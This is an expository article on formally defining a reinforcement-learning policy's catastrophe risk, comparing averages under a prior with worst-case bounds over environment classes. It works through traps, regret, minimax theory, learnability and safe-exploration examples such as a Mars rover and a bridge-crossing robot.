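# Defining a policy's catastrophe risk: the average under a prior or the worst case over a class of environments

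## Environments, policies and what counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophe risk of a policy is the probability that an agent following it causes irreversible harm. The concept comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. A policy that is harmless in one environment may be catastrophic in another, and the agent's designers seldom know exactly which environment it will meet. They therefore have a list of probabilities, one for each environment they consider possible. To compare two policies, or to hold one to a limit, they must reduce the list to a single number, either by averaging over the environments or by taking the highest probability.

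### Histories, policies and environments

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that records how good the outcome was. A *history* is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards in one run. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history up to that point. An *environment* is a rule that gives the distribution of the next observation and reward for every history and action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use definitions this broad in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* because they want results about advanced agents in the real world. Under these definitions, an environment may change its behaviour over time, have mostly unobservable workings and never restart. A learning algorithm counts as a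 single policy because its rule from histories to actions stays fixed, even though its behaviour changes as the history grows.

A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. Write π for the policy, ν for the environment, a for actions and o for observations. The probability of a sequence is then a product:

P(a₁o₁a₂o₂…) = π(a₁) × ν(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁o₁) × ν(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × …

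*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the calculation with a bird that steps on levers to obtain seeds. Suppose the bird flips a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2 for its first move, and lever 1 yields nothing 30% of the time. The history "lever 1, no seeds" then has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability of a set of histories is the sum of their probabilities, and a standard theorem of measure theory extends this result to infinite runs.

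Much of the literature uses a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The same *Introduction* proves that any environment becomes an MDP if the state is the whole history so far, so a result about MDPs loses generality mainly when it also assumes few states.

An *environment class* is the set of environments that a definition or a guarantee ranges over. It can be a short list or a very large set. Cohen and colleagues, for example, include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A *prior* gives each environment in the class a weight before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior* by multiplying each environment's weight by the probability of the observations so far under that environment, then rescaling the weights to sum to one.

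Authors differ on what the prior represents. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a prior that expresses the decision maker's subjective belief from one that describes how nature draws the environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, interpret the prior as the designer's uncertainty, not the agent's. The average is calculated the same way under every interpretation, but it is a frequency that someone could observe over many deployments only if the prior describes how nature draws the environment.

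### Catastrophe as a set of histories

A *catastrophe* is a designated set of histories that must not occur. Cohen and colleagues treat an agent as destroyed if the history of its run falls in such a set. They decline to say exactly which histories belong to it, because destruction is hard to pin down. One could count an agent as destroyed when all its future rewards are zero, but if the agent had first arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine, it is unclear that anything has been destroyed. To show that a formal definition nevertheless exists, they imagine a particular person at a computer terminal. The set contains every history that at some point would lead this person, when asked whether the agent seems destroyed, to answer yes with probability above 0.9.

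Much engineering work instead marks individual states as unsafe. This is a special case, since the histories that pass through an unsafe state also form a set, but it is sometimes too narrow. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, give the example of a vehicle whose average speed must stay under a limit over some period. No single speed reading breaks this rule, so they label whole or partial trajectories "safe" or "unsafe". Alternatively, an engineer could add the running average to the state, but this enlarges the state space.

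Whether a history belongs to the set depends only on the history, not on the environment that produced it. The same definition of catastrophe therefore applies to every environment in the class, and only the probability of catastrophe changes from one environment to the next. The drawback is that the definition misses harm that leaves no trace in the observations. A commenter on the *Introduction* makes this point about loss functions that depend only on what the agent does and sees, noting that most people do not stop caring about their children when blindfolded. To cover unseen harm, designers have to include some record of it in the history they judge, even if the agent has no access to that record.

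Marklund and colleagues instead define catastrophe as a degree of bad performance. They compare an agent's expected return with two reference values. The baseline value is the return if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is the return from a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, and is typically far lower. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, while an agent whose performance drops most of the way to the orthogonal value has undone much of what people achieved. This measure captures how severe a catastrophe is, which a plain set of histories does not. But because it is an expectation, large gains in most runs can offset ruin in a few, whereas a set of histories keeps the probability of ruin separate from the gains.

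### Why the risk covers the whole run

A catastrophe at the 25th step counts even if the agent got through the first 24 safely. If the risk is 10% at each of 25 steps, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the chance of a catastrophe during the run is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. To keep the risk of the whole run down to 1%, the agent would need a risk of about 0.04% at each step. A per-step risk therefore means little without the number of steps.

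In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs over all steps. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given no earlier catastrophe. Because these probabilities are conditional, their product is exactly the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, even if the steps are not independent.

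Ordinary learning theory adds up payoffs, and a learner normally meets its standard if its average loss per step goes to zero. Such a learner may make 100 serious mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the total keeps rising. That standard is reasonable for a program that recommends films, but it is useless when the first serious mistake ends the run.

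*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how choosing a route by its average reward per trip can lead to the wrong choice. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk on each trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route, but a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

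In safe reinforcement learning, a limit on whole-run risk is called a joint chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to stay in a safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated risk. This constraint is hard to optimise directly, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation replaces the whole-run probability with the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is never lower than the true value. The sum is nearly exact when risks are small. For example, 25 steps at 0.04% each give 1%. At 10% per step, the sum is 250%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

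### The two-action example

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. The agent starts in a state with two actions, a and b. As long as it takes action a, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. A second environment is the same except that the two actions are swapped, so b is safe and a leads to the state with reward 0. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

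The catastrophe here is the set of histories in which the agent reaches the second state. A policy that always takes action a has probability 0 of catastrophe in the first environment and probability 1 in the second.

The second state is a *trap*, from which the agent can never recover the value it lost by entering. Kosoy defines traps through *regret*, the value a policy loses relative to a stated comparison policy, usually the best one for the same environment. In the swapped environment, a policy that always takes *a* earns one point of reward less per step than the policy that always takes *b*, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. A trap is a state after which regret must grow at least that fast. When safety is at stake instead of reward, regret measures the lost probability of a safe run.

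In an older version, from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the agent's first output alone determines whether it enters "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or "hell", where every later reward is 0. The *Introduction* assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to one environment of this kind and 0.6 to its opposite. A single observation then makes the posterior certain, but the agent's first action has already left it either safe or in the trap, so no policy can be sure of safety in both environments.

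### Resets and recoverable mistakes

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assumption. One common assumption is that the agent acts in episodes and returns to its starting state after each. In the two-action example, an agent with resets could enter the trap once, lose the rest of that episode and choose correctly in all the others. Its average loss would approach zero as the number of episodes grew.

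The other common assumption is that the agent can reach any state from any other. Researchers call such an MDP communicating, and many use "ergodic" for the same idea or a closely related one. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives the standard measure, the diameter. This is the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. An MDP is communicating if its diameter is finite. A classical lower bound on regret grows with the square root of the diameter, so mistakes add more regret where the way back is longer. In the two-action example there is no way back, so the diameter is infinite. Later work has relaxed the condition somewhat, but Zamir and colleagues note that without resets, some structural assumption of this sort is still necessary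 for average regret to vanish.

A less visible way around the problem is to measure how much better another policy would do from the agent's current state, rather than how much better it would have done from the start. Bounds on this quantity need no assumption about reachability. They also disregard past mistakes, because once the agent is in the trap every action gives a reward of 0, so whatever it does there is optimal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) groups this comparison with resets and communicating MDPs as another way of assuming that the agent can recover from any error.

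These assumptions suit a board game or a simulator but fit machinery badly. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. An algorithm that relies on errors being recoverable fails badly when they are not. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret on sufficiently general classes of environments, under the episodic comparison, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. Training in a laboratory where every error is recoverable delays the problem, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations after deployment.

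Without the assumptions, the agent needs information from another source. Its designers can build in knowledge of which actions are safe, or they can provide a *mentor* (Kosoy's term is "advisor"), a human or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose an action. A mentor does not have to be the best possible policy, so several guarantees measure the agent's regret against the mentor.

### Two ways to state the risk

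The *prior-relative risk* of a policy is its probability of catastrophe averaged over the environment class, weighted by the prior. Its *worst-case risk* is its highest probability of catastrophe in any environment in the class. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the corresponding distinction for reward, between policies that maximise expected return under a known prior and policies that minimise the largest regret without one. It identifies this distinction with the older division between Bayesian and frequentist statistics.

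The two definitions can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. In a class of ten equally weighted environments, one policy might have no risk in nine and a 50% risk in the tenth, while another has a 10% risk in all ten. The first policy has a lower prior-relative risk than the second (5% against 10%) but a higher worst-case risk (50% against 10%). Kleine Buening and colleagues found a similar tension in experiments on reward. Policies designed against the least favourable prior were more robust than policies designed for a uniform prior, although the optimal policy for the uniform prior has, by construction, the highest average reward under that prior.

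## Stating the two definitions and converting one into the other

Under either definition, a limit on catastrophe risk has the same form: a number calculated from the policy's risks in the various environments must not exceed a tolerance ε. Write M for the environment class, w(ν) for the prior weight of environment ν, and C for the set of catastrophic histories. Let r(π, ν) be the probability that policy π in environment ν produces a history in C within a horizon of T steps. The prior-relative definition requires

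Σ w(ν) × r(π, ν) ≤ ε, summing over all ν in M,

and the worst-case definition requires

sup r(π, ν) ≤ ε, taking the supremum over all ν in M.

The supremum is the smallest number that none of the risks exceeds. In a finite class, it is the highest risk. An infinite class may have no highest risk. For example, if the risks are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each is below 1, but their supremum is 1. If the prior is over a continuous range of environments, the average is an integral instead of a sum.

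Both formulas come from statistics. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered rules that minimise the average risk under a prior and rules that minimise the maximum risk, where risk means expected loss plus the cost of gathering data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and gathering data has no cost, the risk is the probability of error. Catastrophe risk has the same form, with a loss of 1 for histories in C and 0 for all others. Wald (1949), in an article also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, had already removed a continuity assumption that ruled out many such losses.

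The weighted sum is the probability of catastrophe when one environment is drawn from the prior and kept for the whole run. Moldovan and Abbeel show that averaging the transition probabilities and treating the result as a single environment gives wrong answers. Suppose that an action takes the agent home in one environment and does nothing in another, and that each has weight 1/2. An agent that keeps repeating the action has a 50% chance of ever getting home. In the averaged environment, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so the agent is almost certain to get home eventually. When Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring Mars, a safety constraint calculated from averaged transitions performed as badly as no constraint, even at a nominal safety level of 98%.

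### Choosing the class, the catastrophe and the horizon

Adding an environment to the class can raise a policy's worst-case risk but never lower it. It can raise or lower the average, because the new environment takes weight from the others. Under the worst-case definition, the designers choose only which environments to include. Under the prior-relative definition, they must also set the weights, and leaving an environment out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

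An earlier workshop version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper offers three definitions of catastrophe. In the first, the agent loses the ability to return to where it started, like a crawling robot stuck in earthquake rubble. In the second, it leaves a set of states that an expert has declared safe, such as the ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which a helicopter would still land if its controls shut down. In the third, its expected reward falls below a minimum, which would suit a chemical plant that has to cover its costs while it experiments. This third definition limits an expectation, so it does not define a set of histories.

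Moldovan and Abbeel also construct a small environment in which no list of forbidden states can separate a safe policy from an unsafe one. Two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 80% and the other always ends in a trap. A list that forbids the shared state rules out both policies, and any other list admits both.

The risk of a fixed policy never falls as the horizon T grows. T need not be a fixed number of steps. Moldovan and Abbeel define it as the moment when the operators recall the agent, perhaps because fuel is running low. With the setting they used for Mars, the recall comes after 1,000 steps on average. Their algorithm replans after every step and reapplies the safety limit each time. A level of 98% therefore limits the risk of each plan, but the constraint doesn't stop the risks of successive plans from adding up over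 the 15,000 steps of the simulation.

### Absolute and excess risk

The quantity r(π, ν) is an *absolute* risk. The *excess* risk is the amount by which it exceeds the risk of the safest policy available in the same environment:

r(π, ν) − min r(π′, ν), taking the minimum over all policies π′.

Designers need the excess version when catastrophe is unavoidable in some environments. If an asteroid destroys the agent in one environment whatever it does, every policy has a worst-case absolute risk of 1, even though some policies are careful and others reckless. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure regret instead of reward for the same reason, since the worst environment for reward could be one where all rewards are zero. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that maximising worst-case reward can produce an agent that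 pursues the wrong goal when some situations offer little reward even to the best policy.

Switching from absolute to excess risk preserves the ranking of policies by average risk under a prior, because it subtracts the same constant from every policy's average. But it can reverse their worst-case ranking. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 30% in environment A and 0% in environment B. One policy has risks of 30% in A and 25% in B, and another has 40% in A and 0% in B. The first policy has the lower worst-case absolute risk (30% against 40%), but the second has the lower worst-case excess risk (10% against 25%).

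The safest policy in the formula is a demanding comparison, because it may be one that only someone who knew the environment would choose. Kleine Buening and colleagues split average regret into the part that even the best policy for the prior would have and the part that comes from using a worse policy. The same split works for catastrophe risk. Suppose the two environments of the two-action example have weight 0.4 each, and a third, in which both actions lead to the trap, has weight 0.2. An agent that always takes action *a* has an average risk of 0.6. No policy could avoid 0.2 of this, and the other 0.4 comes from not knowing which environment the agent is in. An agent that takes *a* and then *b* falls into the trap in all three environments, so its average risk is 1. The additional 0.4 comes from using a worse policy.

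Excess risk can be zero even when catastrophe is certain, so designers can't use it to decide whether to deploy an agent at all. For that decision they need the absolute risk, or a comparison that includes leaving the agent switched off. Excess risk and absolute risk are equal when every environment in the class has some policy with no risk.

### Safety under a belief and safety whatever nature does

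Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safe exploration is prior-relative and absolute. An exploring policy is safe at level 1 − ε if there is a return policy for which

average over the belief of P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ 1 − ε.

The belief is a prior or posterior over the environment's dynamics. The agent must use the same return policy in every environment in the belief. Moldovan and Abbeel considered requiring only that each environment have some way home. They rejected this because of a case with two equally likely environments, where the way home from a certain state is through action U in one and action L in the other. A way home certainly exists, but an agent that goes to this state will not know which action to take.

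In the Mars simulation, the belief came from orbital measurements of the terrain, and the danger was that the rover would enter a crater it could not climb out of. Complete safety was impossible. At a safety level of 98%, the rover reduced the uncertainty of its map by 7,680 units of entropy, and at 70% by 35,975. With no safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty by only 3,214. Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. This condition guarantees safety under the original definition but excludes some safe policies.

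At the opposite extreme, a worst-case definition can set ε to zero and let the class contain anything nature might do. A policy then fails if even one possible history is catastrophic. Avoiding catastrophe takes priority over reward, and the agent tries to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. This definition is useful only if a single policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does. The two-action example has no such policy, because each environment has a different safe policy.

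Whether such a policy exists depends on how the designers define the catastrophe set. Suppose a judge labels histories by their observations alone, and the class contains every computable environment. For any observation the judge would label catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does, so no policy qualifies. The designers can either remove such environments from the class or count a history as catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrous decision after observations it should have been able to handle. The second option would count a self-driving car speeding through a residential street and hitting a pedestrian, but not a car being crushed by a falling tree. It also makes the judge's job harder, because a capable agent could make disastrous decisions that look harmless to a person.

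### From the worst case to the average and back

A worst-case bound implies the same bound on the average under every prior, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value. Conversely, if the average bound holds under every prior, the worst-case bound holds too, because one possible prior puts all its weight on the worst environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the matching result for regret, that a policy's worst-case regret equals its highest average regret over all priors.

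An average bound under a single prior implies much less about any one environment. Since no term in the sum is negative, the term for environment ν cannot exceed the total:

w(ν) × r(π, ν) ≤ ε, so r(π, ν) ≤ ε / w(ν).

If a policy's average risk over 100 equally weighted environments is 0.1%, its risk in any one environment is at most 0.001 / 0.01, or 10%. It reaches this bound if its risk is 10% in one environment and zero in the other 99. With N equally weighted environments, the bound on the worst case is N times the average risk. Kosoy notes the same factor for regret.

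With unequal weights, the conversion gives a weaker bound for environments that are unlikely under the prior. Suppose the weights on an infinite list of environments are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the average risk is again at most 0.1%.

| Place in the list | Prior weight | ε divided by the weight | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.032 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 1/512 | 0.512 | 51.2% |
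| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.024 | none |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | about 1,049 | none |

From the tenth environment on, the quotient exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the probability of catastrophe. A policy could be certain to cause a catastrophe in every environment from the eleventh onwards and still pass, because those environments together hold less than 0.1% of the prior. To guarantee a risk below 10% in the twentieth environment, the designers would have to get the average below about one in ten million.

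By Markov's inequality, a bound on the average risk also limits how much of the prior can lie on dangerous environments. If the environments with a risk above δ have a total weight W, they contribute at least δ × W to the average. Since the average is at most ε, W ≤ ε/δ. With an average risk of 0.1%, environments with a risk above 10% hold at most 1% of the prior, and those with a risk above 1% hold at most 10%. In the class of 100 equally weighted environments, at most ten can therefore have a risk above 1%.

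When the prior covers a continuous range of environments, Markov's inequality still limits the total probability of the dangerous ones, but dividing by the weight of a single environment is impossible. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars model, for example, the heights can take any value, so every exact map of the terrain has probability zero. Markov's inequality doesn't identify the dangerous maps, and the real terrain may be among them.

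Converting a bound that holds in most environments into a bound on the average means allowing for the exceptions. If the risk is at most δ in environments that make up a fraction 1 − η of the prior, and unknown in the rest, the average is at most (1 − η) × δ + η, because the unknown risk could be as high as 1. With a limit of 0.1% over 99% of the prior, the average is at most about 1.1%, and almost all of that comes from the environments without a limit.

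### Least favourable priors

Averages also show how low worst-case risk can be. For any prior, the lowest average risk any policy can attain is a lower limit on every policy's worst-case risk. In the two-action example with equal weights, every policy has an average risk of at least 50%, so no policy has a worst-case risk below 50%. A prior that makes this lower limit as high as possible is called *least favourable*.

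Wald showed that, under certain conditions, the lowest possible worst-case risk equals the lowest average risk under a least favourable prior. A *minimax* policy, which achieves that worst-case risk, is then also Bayes-optimal for that prior, meaning that no policy has a lower average risk under it. The proof treats the problem as a game between the agent, which chooses a policy, and an opponent, nature, which chooses the prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning, for both reward and regret, when there are finitely many environments, states and actions and the horizon is finite. The game can then be written as a table with a row for each deterministic policy and a column for each environment. The agent randomises over rows and nature over columns, and the equality follows from von Neumann's theorem on such games.

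The agent must be free to randomise. In the two-action example, always taking the same action has a worst-case risk of 100%. Choosing an action with a single coin toss and then keeping to it makes the risk 50% in each environment, which matches the lower limit from equal weights. The coin-tossing policy is therefore minimax, and equal weights are the least favourable prior.

Always taking *a* also has an average risk of 50% under equal weights, so both it and tossing the coin are optimal for the least favourable prior. A minimax policy must therefore be Bayes-optimal for that prior, but this condition is not sufficient. Wald gives a simple additional check. If a policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior and its worst-case risk equals its average risk under that prior, the policy is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

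A least favourable prior need not resemble anyone's beliefs. Wald proved that such a prior puts no weight on environments where the minimax policy's risk is below its maximum. It can therefore give zero weight to an environment that the agent will almost certainly meet, because the policy's risk is lower there. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the least favourable prior depends on the problem, so designers cannot use a standard prior, such as equal weights, instead of calculating it.

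The equality can fail in infinite classes. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, repeat a classic counterexample in which the agent and nature each name a fraction of the form 1/n and the smaller fraction wins. Similarly, suppose a robot must choose a speed from 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and breaks if it exceeds an unknown limit from the same list. However the robot chooses, even at random, some environments have a limit so low that it almost certainly breaks, so every policy has a worst-case risk of 1. But for any given prior, the robot can make its average risk as small as its designers like by choosing a low enough speed, so the best average risk is 0 under every prior.

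The equality holds again if the class is compact and the risks satisfy a continuity condition. Roughly, a class is compact if every infinite sequence of its environments contains environments that get closer and closer to an environment in the class. The speed limits approach zero, but no environment in the class has a limit of zero. Adding one restores the equality, because every policy fails under a prior that puts all its weight on that environment. Duanmu and colleagues also prove the equality for any bounded risk if the priors include a wider kind, which can give each environment in an infinite list a weight of zero while the whole list has weight one. Catastrophe probabilities are always bounded, so this result applies to them, but such a prior is very different from an ordinary list of weights.

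### When vanishing regret makes the definitions agree

Learning theory often studies what happens as the horizon grows, with regret normalised to lie between 0 and 1. In a finite class with fixed positive weights, the choice between average and worst case then makes no difference. If m is the smallest weight, the division rule gives

average regret ≤ worst-case regret ≤ average regret / m.

Since m does not change with the horizon, one of these quantities goes to zero exactly when the other does. The same holds for excess risk when the designers choose a new policy for each horizon.

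In an infinite list of environments, the weights must shrink towards zero, so no positive m exists. Suppose the policy for horizon n has no regret in the first n environments and the maximum regret of 1 in all later ones. With the halving weights, its average regret is 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, but its worst-case regret stays at 1. The regret in each environment eventually falls to zero, but this takes longer for environments further down the list, and no finite horizon is long enough for all of them.

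Even in a finite class, agreement in the limit does not help someone who must judge a policy against a fixed tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem for reward. In their example, a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much as "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and a mouse that still goes to the corner loses half the maximum reward in those mazes. Its average loss in training is 0.5%, so a training process that accepts any policy within 1% of the best average may accept this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes at deployment, its average loss rises to 45%. They prove that a policy can pass the average test and still pursue the wrong goal when the situations that reveal the difference between the goals have a total weight no greater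 than the tolerance.

They also prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best average reward under every distribution over the same situations. This assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. Without that assumption, the bound on the average-reward gap becomes ε plus the lowest possible worst-case regret, which is half the maximum in the two-action example.

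## Checking whether any learner can meet the definition

A limit on catastrophe risk is useful only if some agent can satisfy it. A policy that meets the limit has to exist. If the agent must also do its job well, it has to learn enough about its environment to approach the policy that someone who knew the environment would choose. The policy also has to be computable in a reasonable time. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. An agent that can safely do nothing meets any limit without learning anything, and a good policy may exist that no fast algorithm can find.

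### A class with no safe policy

No policy can meet a worst-case limit below 50% in the two-action example, as the calculation with equal weights showed. The average risk can be lower. Suppose the prior gives weight p to the first environment, where *a* is safe, and a policy takes *a* first with probability q. Changing actions later can only add to the risk, so the policy does best to repeat its first choice. Its average risk is then

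p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This expression is linear in q, so the lowest average risk is the smaller of its values at q = 0 and q = 1, which are p and 1 − p. To get it down to 1%, the designers must already be 99% sure which action is safe. Even then, the policy that achieves this has a worst-case risk of 100%.

A longer run does not help, since the agent must choose its first action before it has any evidence. Kosoy concludes that every algorithm has regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one of the two environments. This happens because the class contains both environments and the agent has no safe way to tell them apart. If the agent knew it was in the first, for example, it could take *a* forever.

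### What makes a class learnable

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines learnability for agents that discount future rewards. With a discount rate γ just below 1, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has normalised regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. Because the policy may depend on γ, an agent that looks further ahead can spend more time exploring.

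As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no mistake made in a short period is too harmful in any of its environments. For example, every class of bandits is learnable. A bandit is an environment in which each observation depends only on the latest action, like a row of slot machines with fixed odds. Classes of communicating environments with finitely many states are also learnable, even if the agent sees only part of the state. A countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are.

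A prior does not make an unlearnable class learnable. If every environment in a countable class has positive weight, the average regret of a family of policies goes to zero exactly when its regret goes to zero in each environment. When the class is learnable, the policies with the lowest average regret learn it. In the two-action example, the average regret approaches the average probability of entering the trap, which is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p.

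Learnability also depends on how the designers divide their uncertainty into environments. Suppose they describe the two-action example as a single environment in which a fair coin, tossed once at the start, decides which action is safe. The class then has only one member, so it is trivially learnable. Nobody can predict the coin, so even the best policy for this environment ends in the trap half the time, and an agent that always takes *a* has no regret. That agent's average risk is 50% under either description, but its worst-case risk falls from 100% to 50%.

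Kosoy describes the general version of this effect in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents. Replacing a set of environments with a single environment that picks among them at random leaves every policy's average reward unchanged, but reduces the best policy's regret to zero. A proof that a class is learnable therefore limits excess risk in the long run, but the absolute risk can still be high.

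### Bayes-optimality as a fallback

A broad prior over environments with traps is usually unlearnable, because it gives weight to pairs of environments like the two in the example. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is an extreme case, because its prior covers every computable environment. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that no regret bound can hold for AIXI over the class of computable environments, because the class contains opposite traps.

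The natural requirement is then that the policy be Bayes-optimal for the prior. Kosoy's *computational complexity of rl with traps* notes that Bayes-optimality remains well defined when there are traps, while vanishing regret is no longer a workable requirement. But a Bayes-optimal policy can still be dangerous. If the prior gives the two environments weights of 70% and 30%, the best policy has an average risk of 30%. Designers who want to limit the risk to 1% should therefore not deploy the agent, or should get more information first.

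### Classes the agent can study safely

Some classes with traps are learnable because the agent can gather the information it needs before it has to take a risk. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two card games.

In one game, a card is missing from a deck of 52. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and has one chance to name the missing card. A wrong answer loses the game for good, and so does never answering. There are 52 possible environments, and in each one 51 of the 52 answers lose the game. But a player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared cannot answer wrongly. Seeing all 51 takes about 230 looks on average, and after 432 looks the chance that any of them has yet to appear is below 1%.

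In the other game, the deck has an extra copy of one card. No single draw proves which card has the extra copy, so the player draws many times and names the card that appeared most often. The chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the number of draws grows, but never reaches it.

A player of the missing-card game can therefore achieve a worst-case risk of zero if there is no deadline. With the duplicate card, the player can bring the worst-case risk as close to zero as desired but can't reach zero. In the two-action example, no policy has a worst-case risk below 50%. All three examples include irreversible mistakes, but they differ in what the agent can learn before risking one. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of fully observed MDPs with the same states, an algorithm can decide whether there are policies that bring the worst-case risk of failure as close to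 zero as desired. Their result doesn't require a mentor or assume that mistakes are reversible.

### Expanding the set of safe actions

Many learning algorithms follow a rule called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent assumes that an untested action is as good as it could plausibly be, tries it, and corrects itself if the result is worse than it assumed. In an environment with traps, the agent can safely be optimistic only when testing an action would do little harm, and it has to be pessimistic about any action whose result it could not undo.

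The *expanding safety envelope*, one of the research directions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, applies this idea. The designers start with some actions that they know to be safe, at least one in every state the agent can reach by using them. An action counts as safe if it does not reduce the value the agent can obtain in the long run. For each environment in the class, the designers list safe actions for every state, including at least one that is optimal. The agent then proceeds as follows:

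1. It finds the actions that are on the list of every environment it still considers possible.
2. It uses only these actions, choosing among them at random, and observes what they do.
3. It discards the environments that its observations contradict.
4. It repeats the process, since an action that was unsafe only in the discarded environments is now safe in all the remaining ones.

The process stops when the agent finds no new safe actions. By then, it has either found enough to follow an optimal policy or reached the limit of what it can study safely.

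Suppose a delivery robot must cross a river by the north or south bridge and then take the left or right lift up the far bank. One bridge and one lift are sound, and the others collapse under the robot's weight. This gives four environments. A gauge at the depot shows which bridge is sound, and a second gauge on the far bank shows which lift is. In the environment where the north bridge and the left lift are sound, the robot proceeds like this:

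| Round | Environments still possible | Newly safe actions | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Read the depot gauge | The north bridge is sound |
| 2 | 2 | Cross the north bridge, read the far gauge | The left lift is sound |
| 3 | 1 | Take the left lift | The delivery succeeds |

A robot that guessed at both points would have a 75% chance of disaster. With the envelope, the risk is zero in all four environments.

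If the far gauge is missing, the process stops on the far bank. The robot knows that one lift is sound but has no safe way to find out which. The guarantees Kosoy has in mind compare an agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe. By that standard the robot has acted correctly, although it never makes the delivery.

The limitation is more serious when the gauge itself may be wrong. Suppose the prior puts 0.1% of its weight on environments where the depot gauge always points to the weak bridge, with half of that weight on the north bridge being weak and half on the south. When the gauge points north, neither bridge is safe in every remaining environment, so the envelope never grows beyond reading the gauge. Reading it again does not help, because a gauge that is always wrong points the same way each time.

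A robot that relies on the gauge has an average risk of 0.1% at the bridge, which satisfies a prior-relative limit of 1%, but its worst-case risk is 100%. Any policy that always crosses has a worst-case risk of at least 50%, as in the two-action example, because the reading is the same whichever bridge is sound.

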